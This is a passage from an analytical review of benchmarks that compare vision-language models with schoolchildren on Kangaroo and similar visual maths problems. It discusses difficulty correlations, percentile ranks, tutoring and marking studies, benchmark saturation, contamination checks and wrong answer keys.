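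Ten models scored only 0.46 to 0.69 on the text version, where guessing gives about 0.5. But 15 of the 16 models applied a rule almost perfectly once told it, so their difficulty was in finding the rule. Two models did worse when given the attributes as text than when given the pictures, so changing the format can itself lower scores. The task resembles the odd-one-out and pattern questions in primary aptitude tests, though it is not school maths.

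Neither study breaks its results down by school year, so they don't show whether seeing is the bigger problem on items for young children. Yang and colleagues' method would work on SMART-840 with two changes. First, the method relies on a stronger model than the one under test to write the descriptions, so a person would have to write them for the best current models. Second, it would need more items than the 107 figure-based ones in grades 1 and 2. If a model fails 60 of those, the estimated share of failures that better perception would fix has a margin of error of about ±13 points. Pooling grades 1 to 4 would roughly double the number of items.

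## Comparing models with children

Children, like models, misread drawings and reach wrong conclusions. If both fail on the same problems, a teacher could use pupils' results to predict where a model will go wrong. Otherwise, a model may have the same average score as a class but a pattern of errors unlike any pupil's.

### Whether the same problems are hard for both

Cherian and colleagues tested this on SMART-840. They gave a model 1 for each problem it solved and 0 for each it missed, then correlated these marks with five measures: the difficulty index, the discrimination index, the setters' points, the entropy of the children's answers and the time children took. Entropy measures how widely the answers spread over the five options. It is zero if all the children pick the same option and highest if they split evenly. For time, the researchers only separated problems above the median from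 the rest.

The table covers GPT-4o, Gemini-Pro and Claude-3 in all twelve grades. The last column gives the sign expected if models struggled where children do.

| Measure | Lowest | Highest | Average | Expected sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difficulty index (high = easy) | −0.09 | 0.27 | 0.13 | + |
| Setters' points, rescaled so that high = easy | −0.10 | 0.30 | 0.08 | + |
| Entropy of children's answers | −0.26 | 0.10 | −0.13 | − |
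| Time taken, if slow problems count as 1 | −0.27 | 0.14 | −0.07 | − |
| Discrimination index | −0.25 | 0.17 | −0.07 | − |

The expected sign for discrimination is negative because very easy problems have a low discrimination index, so a solver who mostly gets those right will do best where the index is low.

Cherian and colleagues conclude that the models' results do not correlate significantly with young children's, and that the models rely on a different type of reasoning. But all five averages have the sign expected if models and children found the same problems hard. Most of the correlations on single papers, which have 120 or 150 problems each, are small enough to be due to chance. Averaged over all six papers, the correlation with the difficulty index is weak but above zero, at about 0.14 for GPT-4o and Claude-3 and 0.1 for Gemini-Pro, with a margin of about ±0.07.

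The researchers also interpreted the sign of the entropy correlations backwards. They expected a positive correlation if the same problems confused models and children. But a mark of 1 means a correct answer, so a positive correlation would mean that models did better on problems that confused children. The negative correlations mean that models failed more often on those problems. The researchers' "surprising" result that models find it easier to solve problems that take children longer has the same fault, unless they coded the quick problems as 1, which the paper does not specify.

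### How strong the correlation could be

Imagine a solver whose chance of solving each problem equals the share of children who solved it. It finds exactly the same problems hard as the children do, but each single answer still depends partly on luck. The expected correlation between its marks and the difficulty index is

r = s / √(m(1 − m)),

where m is the children's average success rate and s is the standard deviation of the success rates across problems. In SMART-840, m is 0.64. If s were 0.15, r would be 0.15/0.48 = 0.31, and a child picked at random from the entrants would have about the same correlation. GPT-4o's 0.14 is a little under half of that.

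A narrow range of difficulty and guessing also lower the figure. Setters choose problems to suit an age group, which narrows the range, and with s = 0.10 the same solver would reach only 0.21. GPT-4o answered about a third of the problems with pictures correctly, which, after correcting for guessing, means it knew the answer to about one in six. Correct guesses occur on easy and hard problems alike, so they weaken any agreement.

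Torres-Camps and colleagues repeated the analysis on the 114 M3Kang problems with pupils' results and could not reproduce the SMART-840 trends. Their correlations with the difficulty index, for seven models at eight levels, range from −0.57 to 0.92. Claude 4 Sonnet's correlation is −0.39 at the lowest level and 0.92 at the next. They suggest that models may reason in fundamentally different ways. But with about 14 problems per level, a rank correlation has to reach about 0.54 to be unlikely by chance. Only two of the 56 correlations clearly exceed that, and chance alone would produce about three.

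This is worse for strong models because they miss so few problems. A model that misses only one of 14 problems gets a correlation of 0.45 if pupils found that problem the hardest, and −0.45 if they found it the easiest. Gemini 2.5 Pro's correlations range from −0.54 to 0.44, so each probably depends on one or two missed problems. Torres-Camps and colleagues also compared the models with the top 1% of entrants, about 85 pupils per level, and those correlations range just as widely. These pupils probably solve nearly every problem, which leaves little variation to correlate with.

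The two studies also used opposite weightings, with Cherian and colleagues giving the highest weight to the problems that setters thought easiest and Torres-Camps and colleagues giving it to the hardest. The same behaviour therefore produces correlations with opposite signs. GPT-4o, the only model in both studies, has an average correlation of −0.15 with the M3Kang weights, so it did better on the easier problems, as in SMART-840. Its average correlation with the difficulty index is 0.05, with a margin of about ±0.19. That is compatible with both SMART-840's 0.14 and zero, so the failed replication is weak evidence either way.

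Models do worse on figure-based problems than on text-only ones, while pupils do not. This gap is measured over hundreds of problems, so it is much better evidence of a difference between models and pupils than results on a few problems, which could be luck. It still doesn't establish that models reason differently, because a child with poor eyesight could show the same gap and reason just like their classmates.

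### What a fairer test would use

Averaging over many attempts removes much of the luck. The imaginary solver above would reach a correlation of 0.59 with five runs per problem, compared with 0.31 with one. Averaging helps only if a model's answers vary between runs.

Researchers can also average over models. *RIDE* (2025) compares difficulty ratings from the competition website Art of Problem Solving with the average accuracy of many language models, and reports a rank correlation of −0.52. Models thus do worse on problems that people rate as harder, and the correlation is much stronger than for any single model in SMART-840. Part of the reason may be that competition problems vary more in difficulty than those in one Kangaroo paper. The models have to be varied as well as numerous, since difficulty estimates from 11 models of the Qwen family alone agreed poorly with both human ratings and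 average accuracy.

A score also needs a natural baseline, such as how well one child's answers agree with the other children's. Contest organisers hold the individual answers and could calculate this. Without this baseline, nobody can tell whether 0.14 is low for a solver with GPT-4o's ability.

Scoring every wrong answer as 0 hides which wrong answer was chosen. In the jigsaw problem, a child who ignores the shapes may choose 24 or 33, but GPT-4o chose 18. If few children chose 18, GPT-4o and the children failed in different ways, although each gets a 0. *LEVANTE-bench* (2026), a comparison of vision-language models with children on several cognitive tasks, describes an earlier method that compares the whole distribution of children's answers with a model's. It also notes that earlier comparisons lacked results from children of many ages on many tasks. Comparing distributions would be possible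 on SMART-840, because Cherian and colleagues needed the distribution of children's choices to calculate entropy.

### Percentiles and school years

Torres-Camps and colleagues also calculated where each model would have ranked among the Catalan entrants of 2024. The table gives the percentage of entrants each model beat when tested on the English version of the problems. Level 0 is for pupils of about 10 and level 7 for those of about 17.

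| Model | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 87 | 96 | 98 | >99 | >99 | >99 | >99 | >99 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 72 | 86 | 94 | >99 | >99 | >99 | >99 | 98 |
| Kimi-Thinking-2506 | 47 | 58 | 74 | 97 | 95 | 95 | 95 | 78 |
| GPT-4o | 37 | 47 | 62 | 94 | 89 | 89 | 77 | 62 |
| Phi-4 | 19 | 29 | 26 | 56 | 62 | 40 | 22 | 17 |

Most of the models' percentile ranks jump between levels 2 and 3, probably because pupils did badly on the dozen or so problems left at level 3, so a modest score was enough to beat many of them. Even Phi-4, a small model that solves only 29% of M3Kang, makes this jump. Kimi's rise from the 47th percentile at level 0 to the 97th at level 3 may therefore not mean that it is much better at thirteen-year-olds' maths than at ten-year-olds'.

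A percentile based on so few problems is also unstable. If pupils' scores on 14 problems have a standard deviation of 2.5, one more correct answer lifts a solver from the 47th percentile to about the 63rd. Percentiles also vary with language. At level 6, Kimi was at the 95th percentile in English but the 18th in languages with little presence on the internet.

In the American results for 2024, a model's percentile depends heavily on the comparison group. Cherian and colleagues placed GPT-4o at the 57th percentile among first-graders and the 30th among second-graders, for the same answers to the same test. Claude-3 Sonnet was at the 8th percentile in grade 6 and the 73rd in grade 9. They also give national ranks, such as 49th for GPT-4o in grade 1. These ranks must count distinct point totals, not children, because 49th place among thousands of children would be far above the 57th percentile.

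A school-year equivalent is the year whose typical pupil gets the same score on the same problems. Finding it requires typical pupils from several years to answer those problems, but contest entrants are volunteers and may not be typical. On the SMART-840 problems for grades 1 and 2, GPT-4o scored about 42% and first-graders averaged 58.8%, so its equivalent on those problems would be below first grade. On the problems for grades 11 and 12, it scored 50%, about 15 points below the average for each grade. No younger pupils answered those problems, so the grade that would average 50% is unknown.

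Even a proper match between a model's score and a child's would hide how unevenly the model does across different kinds of problems. GPT-4o's performance differed between problems with and without pictures, while a child with the same total score would probably have done about equally well on both.

The same difficulty affects the most quoted human comparison, from MathGames. Cocchieri and colleagues compared six vision-language models with the finalists of the 2024 Italian championship. All six scored below the average of the 1,413 finalists aged 11 to 13. Yet Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking matched the top finalists aged 18 to 20, and Gemini 1.5 Pro matched the average for that older group. Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking's results therefore do not correspond to a single age.

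The researchers attribute the difference to topics. Across all years, geometry and algebra make up half of the picture problems for ages 18 to 20 but about a third of those for ages 11 to 13. The younger group gets more logic and combinatorics, on which Gemini scores lower. The older group also had only 12 problems, so each answer was worth 8 percentage points. The finalists had already passed earlier rounds, and the reasoning models that did best on the written problems, such as OpenAI's o3-mini, were excluded because the finals mix written problems and pictures. In this comparison, selected eleven-year-olds beat the vision-language models of 2024 and early 2025 on a mixed paper.

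Other tests compare models with younger children. *KidVis* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured abilities such as tracking, visual memory and recognising incomplete shapes. Children aged 6 to 7 averaged 95.3, while GPT-5 scored 67.3. In *BabyVision*, Gemini 3 Pro Preview also performed worse than six-year-olds. Both tests consist of tasks that young children already do well, so they can expose a particular weakness but are a poor basis for giving a model an age. OpenAI's o1-preview, for example, solved 91% of the text-only Kangaroo problems for grades 11 and 12, which an ordinary six-year-old could not do.

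### From solving problems to helping pupils

Some researchers ask how well a model must do to be useful in school, rather than how it compares with children. For the Visual Reasoning Benchmark, Huti and colleagues set this minimum at 94%, the rate at which their three markers all agreed.

Requiring three people to agree is stricter than requiring one person to be right. Only 43 of the markers' 2,103 answers to the final questions differed from the majority, so the average marker scored 98%. If the aim is to match a competent adult, the threshold should be closer to 98% than 94%. Neither figure is based on observing what teachers or pupils need.

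Suppose a model marks a class's answers to 20 such questions, using its own solutions as the key. At the 94% threshold it would get about one solution wrong, and at the best model's 78% it would get four or five wrong. For each wrong solution, it would mark every pupil who answered correctly as wrong. A teacher who checks the key first could work with a weaker model, while a child using a chatbot alone needs a stronger one. Huti and colleagues worry particularly about errors that nobody notices, because people who have seen a model do well on other tasks stop checking it. They also note that their questions come from selective aptitude exams, near the upper end of difficulty for 11-year-olds, and that a single question and answer cannot test whether a model gives useful hints.

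Marking also requires reading what a pupil wrote. *The Aftermath of DrawEduMath* (Lucy, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models from 2025 on 2,030 images of real pupils' handwritten or hand-drawn work. In one task, pupils had to draw x < 5/2 on a number line. The models answered questions about each image, such as how many triangles the pupil drew, and the researchers compared these answers with ones based on teachers' annotations.

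All 11 models were worse at describing work that contained a mistake than correct work. For answers to the same maths problem, the gap ranged from 6 percentage points for GPT-5 to 10 for Llama 4 Scout. To check whether messy handwriting caused the gap, one of the researchers redrew 336 responses neatly on a digital canvas. Scores generally rose, but the gap remained for all four models tested, at 4 to 10 points.

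The models seem biased towards describing correct work. When a pupil drew 12 squares to represent cups of red paint, a model answered 9, the number in a correct solution. For four models, 29% to 35% of the wrong descriptions of faulty work matched what pupils with correct solutions had done. Scores on correct work may therefore be too high, since a model can sometimes work out what a correct pupil must have drawn without reading the drawing accurately. Asking the same questions with the pupil's work removed would show how often this happens.

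The models did worst on questions about whether the pupil was right. Some scored close to 50% on yes-or-no versions, which is what guessing would give. Some reported mistakes that weren't there, and others missed real ones. A teacher's written description of the work helped, but even with it the models did worse on these questions than they did on other kinds without it. Lucy and colleagues suggest this is because developers train models mostly on correct mathematics, which prepares them well for solving problems but poorly for recognising mistakes.

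A tutor also has to adjust an explanation to the pupil. In *Can Vision Language Models Be Adaptive in Mathematics Education?*, Gao, Yu and colleagues (2026) gave five models ten TIMSS questions, five each from grades 4 and 8. Nine of the questions included a picture. They wrote six pupil profiles based on TIMSS statistics, one each for high, middling and low achievement in each grade, and gave the models varying amounts of this information. Trained annotators rated the 600 responses on nine aspects of adaptivity, such as whether the response took account of what the pupil already knew, and separately on correctness and quality.

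Adaptivity scores did not differ significantly between high, middling and low achievers, and Gao and colleagues infer that the models teach everyone in the same way. The scores alone don't support this, because a perfect tutor would also score the same with every pupil. The responses are better evidence. Some were nearly identical for different pupils, and GPT-5 gave longer explanations to strong pupils than to middling ones, who probably needed them more. Three of the five models never offered a similar exercise for practice.

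The models used information about the pupil when they had it. GPT-5 met 19% of the adaptivity criteria when given only the question, and 68% when also given the pupil's attitude, confidence and previous topics. Adding the pupil's TIMSS score brought no further improvement.

The models ranked differently on correctness and adaptivity. Qwen3-30B was the most adaptive, meeting about 71% of the criteria, but it earned only 55% of the marks for correctness. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 68% for adaptivity and 82% for correctness, and OpenAI's o1 scored 46% and 65%. A benchmark that counts correct answers would rank o1 above Qwen, even though Qwen's explanations, which needed more checking, suited the pupils better.

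## Keeping the test informative as models improve

A benchmark can become less informative through saturation or contamination. It is saturated when the best models score so high that it no longer distinguishes between them. It is contaminated when its problems or answers appear in a model's training data, so a high score may come from memory.

### MATH-Vision from 2024 to 2026

MATH-Vision has public scores going back to its launch. The official leaderboard, on the project site for the MATH-Vision paper, *Measuring Multimodal Mathematical Reasoning* (2024), covers February 2024 to August 2025. Later scores come from comparisons that accompanied two open models by the Chinese company Moonshot. NVIDIA lists results for Kimi K2.5 and its rivals from early 2026, and Kimi (2026), Moonshot's AI service, published a similar table for Kimi K3 in July.

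| Date | Model | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| February 2024 | GPT-4V | 22.8% |
| May 2024 | GPT-4o | 30.4% |
| June 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 38.0% |
| March 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 73.3% |
| August 2025 | GPT-5 | 72.0% |
| Early 2026 | Gemini 3 Pro | 86.1% |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 95.8% |

Adults with at least a high-school diploma averaged 68.8% on a subset of the problems, and Gemini 2.5 Pro passed that figure 13 months after the benchmark's launch. Accuracy rose by 49 percentage points from GPT-4V to GPT-5 and by 24 from GPT-5 to GPT-5.6 Sol. Both gains are about 2.2 on the logit scale, but the first took 18 months and the second took 11. The testers and settings differ between rows, so small differences in accuracy mean little.

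Small models improved too. Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 25.1% in January 2025, and Open-Vision-Reasoner-7B, which also has seven billion parameters, reached 51.8% by July. *Kimi-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes a model that uses only 2.8 billion of its language model's parameters at a time. It scored 36.8% in April 2025, higher than GPT-4o's score from the year before.

The July 2026 comparison also covers BabyVision, on which the best model had scored 49.7% in January.

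| Model | MATH-Vision | MATH-Vision with Python | BabyVision with Python |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 95.8% | 97.8% | 88.9% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 94.8% | 98.6% | 90.5% |
| Kimi K3 | 94.3% | 97.8% | 85.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 92.2% | 96.8% | 83.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 86.7% | 97.1% | 81.2% |

The five models' scores on MATH-Vision span 9.1 points without Python but only 1.8 points with it, and Claude Opus 4.8 moves from last place to fourth. When a setting such as Python access affects scores more than the choice of model does, the test is close to saturation.

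BabyVision's best score rose by about 41 points in six months, although the use of Python may account for part of the gain. The same five models scored between 47% and 60% on PerceptionBench, Moonshot's in-house test of basic visual perception, so high scores on these two tests do not mean that models see well in general.

Developers are also turning to harder mathematics. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, which announces a later model, reports 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level problems, and calls that test saturated as well.

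### The retirement of Kangaroo 2025

Dekoninck and colleagues have retired Kangaroo 2025 from MathArena's active tests, along with AIME, HMMT and their other competition sets. They cite "saturation and contamination concerns" for all of these sets. MathArena now tests models on research mathematics.

There is less evidence of saturation for the Kangaroo than for AIME and HMMT. The Kangaroo still separated strong models released within a few months of each other, with GPT-5.5 scoring more than 20 points above Claude Opus 4.6. Dekoninck and colleagues also describe visual reasoning as still challenging. Contamination is a more serious concern, because the problems had been public for about a year when GPT-5.5 came out.

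Without scores by grade group, we can't tell whether the problems for the youngest children were the last to saturate. Someone might be able to find out from the published answers of earlier models, by working out when a model first solved 90% of each group's problems.

A retired test still has uses. Dekoninck and colleagues recommend competition sets for evaluating smaller models and for measuring whether a new training method helps. *Are We Rewarding the Wrong Module?* (November 2026), a paper on training methods, still uses all 3,040 MATH-Vision problems for this purpose.

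### Detecting contamination

The most direct check for contamination compares a model's accuracy on problems published before and after its training data end. Training data up to late 2025 could include the 2025 Kangaroo papers but not the 2026 ones. Since one year's papers may be harder than another's, the check also needs an older model whose training data predate both.

Suppose the older model scores 60% on the 2025 papers and 55% on the 2026 papers, while the newer model scores 85% and 70%. The older model's 5-point drop suggests that the 2026 papers are a little harder. The newer model drops by 15 points, and the extra 10 may come from memorising the 2025 papers. But with 168 problems a year, the newer model's drop has a margin of error of about ±9 points, so researchers would need several years of papers, or several models, to detect a modest effect.

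Dekoninck and colleagues make a similar check on MathArena's monthly research questions and report that models almost always score about the same on editions from before and after their release. A comparison between two editions is noisy, though. On one set, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 64.2% on the September 2026 edition and 45.7% on the October edition, while GPT-6.1 Sol scored 91.5% and 90.4%. Each edition has about 50 questions, so even Kimi's 18.5-point drop is within the margin of error.

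Researchers can also change a problem so that a memorised answer no longer works. In the staircase problem for grades 1 and 2, the kangaroo climbs 3 steps at a time while the rabbit descends 2 at a time from step 10, and they meet on step 6. If the rabbit starts on step 15 instead, they meet on step 9. A model that has memorised the answer 6 would then fail, and so would one that takes the lowest common multiple of 3 and 2, as Gemini-Pro did, because that gives 6 wherever the rabbit starts.

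A drop in accuracy after such a change can have causes other than memorisation. Redrawing a picture may make it harder to read, and the longer staircase means more counting. To control for this, evaluators can alter some problems that the model cannot have seen and subtract the drop on those. Shuffling the answer options takes less work, but it detects only models that remember the letter, and it requires a new image when the options are part of a screenshot.

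### What the defences cost

The Kangaroo supplies new problems every year, but someone has to crop, translate and check them. Judging by MathArena's figures, testing a model can cost more than creating the test. Creating one monthly edition takes about $100 of model calls and a day of human review, while testing Google's Gemini 4 Argon costs an average of $11.49 per problem, or about $600 for 50 problems. MathArena skipped the July 2026 edition of one of its sets for lack of funding.

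Scores on new papers also can't be compared directly with scores on old ones. Dekoninck and colleagues address this by fitting an item response model to language models' answers instead of pupils'. Language models that have answered both old and new questions link the two sets, much as common items link two school years. For questions a language model has not attempted, they use the score predicted by the item response model. The quality of the link depends on the overlap, so a Kangaroo project would have to run some of the same language models on each year's papers.

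National exams can supply new items whose difficulty for pupils is already known. *KCSAT-ML* (2026) contains 664 maths problems from South Korea's 2014 to 2025 college entrance exams, with official error rates for 339 of them based on hundreds of thousands of candidates. The benchmark comes with scripts that recreate the images from the exam board's public PDFs. However, the exam covers only the end of high school, and developers can train models on the same PDFs.

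**Keeping the items private.** Huti and colleagues withhold the images and answer key of the Visual Reasoning Benchmark, so they work directly with developers who want a model tested, and each new test takes some of the team's time. Withholding this material also doesn't fully protect the benchmark, because a model could have trained on copies of the exam papers and answer documents from elsewhere.

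**Generating variants.** SMART-101, the earlier puzzle set by Cherian and colleagues, starts with 101 children's puzzles and uses programs to produce about 2,000 versions of each. Producing more versions takes almost no effort once the program exists, but each puzzle needs its own program, with rules that keep every version solvable. In the staircase problem, for example, the animals share a step only if the rabbit starts on a multiple of 5.

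Variants can change what a problem tests, as the jigsaw's two sets of answer options show. There are also no pupils' results for the variants. A model that trains on many versions of a puzzle can learn its method, so it may score highly on new versions but still do poorly on other puzzles.

**Separate answers and translation.** Cocchieri and colleagues argue that contamination is unlikely in MathGames because the answers were in separate files from the problems and the original text was in Italian. Both make it harder for a model to memorise a problem with its answer, but neither rules it out. Numbered problems and solutions are easy to match, and a worked solution often repeats enough of the problem to be useful on its own. Models also learn from text in many languages and can use in English what they learned in Italian.

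Releasing the benchmark removes both protections, because the dataset has to put each English problem next to its answer. A better test would compare accuracy on old finals with accuracy on finals held after the models' training cutoff, using both the Italian originals and the translations.

### Saturation by grade and skill

A high average can hide a group of problems that models still fail. Suppose a model solves everything in SMART-840 except two fifths of the 107 picture problems for grades 1 and 2. It misses 43 of the 840 problems and scores 94.9%, the same as GPT-5.5 on Kangaroo 2025. Based on the overall score, the test would seem too easy to be informative, although the model still fails many of the picture problems for the youngest children.

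MATH-Vision's leaderboard gives scores by subject for some models. The table compares GPT-4o, from May 2024, with Step R1-V-Mini, from April 2025. The problem counts are calculated from the published percentages.

| Subject | Problems | Adults | GPT-4o | Step R1-V-Mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Angles | 173 | 33.5% | 17.3% | 66.5% |
| Counting | 67 | 98.5% | 22.4% | 28.4% |
| Descriptive geometry | 104 | 91.3% | 24.0% | 33.7% |
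| Topology | 23 | 99.8% | 34.8% | 30.4% |
| All 16 subjects | 3,040 | 68.8% | 30.4% | 56.6% |

Between these two models, accuracy on angles almost quadrupled, while accuracy on counting rose by 6 points and the newer model solved one fewer topology problem. Adults find counting and topology easy and angles hard. The newer model was twice as accurate as adults on angles but far less accurate on counting.

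The leaderboard gives no subject scores for its eight highest-scoring models, so it doesn't show whether they still do worse at counting than at other subjects. GPT-5.6 Sol's score of 95.8% corresponds to about 128 mistakes, so the model could have failed every counting and topology problem and about 38 others.

Answer format can have a similar effect. *Human-Grounded Multimodal Benchmark with 900K-Scale Aggregated Student Response Distributions* (2026) uses Japan's national school assessment. On its multiple-choice maths questions, models averaged about 85% and differed little, while their scores on open questions varied more. The multiple-choice questions would saturate first, and a combined score would obscure how well the open questions still distinguish between models.

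A model with a better average can also have more uneven results. Huti and colleagues found that Kimi K2.5 and Qwen3-VL, two of the strongest open models they tested, scored nearly 35 points higher on their best question format than on their worst. Builders of a graded benchmark should therefore publish the number of correct answers and the number of problems for each grade, separately for problems with and without pictures. Counts are more useful than percentages because some of these groups are very small.

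In a school-graded test, keeping only the problems that models fail, as MathArena did to build Apex, would invalidate the comparison with pupils, whose averages describe the whole exam paper. It would also put the models used for the selection at a disadvantage, because they failed some of those problems by chance.

### Wrong answer keys and the highest possible score

If 2% of the answer keys are wrong, a solver that makes no mistakes scores 98%. Claude Fable 5's July 2026 score on MATH-Vision was 98.6% with Python, so its answers differ from the key on about 43 problems. Unless the model repeats the key's errors, no more than about 43 keys are wrong. At least 85 of the 128 answers marked wrong for GPT-5.6 Sol without Python are therefore real mistakes.

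Wrong answer keys affect the score for a single grade more than the overall score. Three wrong keys in Kangaroo 2025 would lower the highest possible overall score to 98.2%. If all three were in one group of 28 problems, that group's maximum would be 89%, and even a perfect solver would seem weak at that age. In the Visual Reasoning Benchmark, differences between models that score above about 94% may depend mostly on questions where the three human markers disagreed.

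Known errors in an answer key can also help detect contamination. A model that works the problems out should get the correct answers, so one that repeatedly gives the key's wrong answers has probably seen the key. Benchmark builders can run this check if they keep a list of every answer they correct, though they should leave out problems where the wrong answer is a common mistake.
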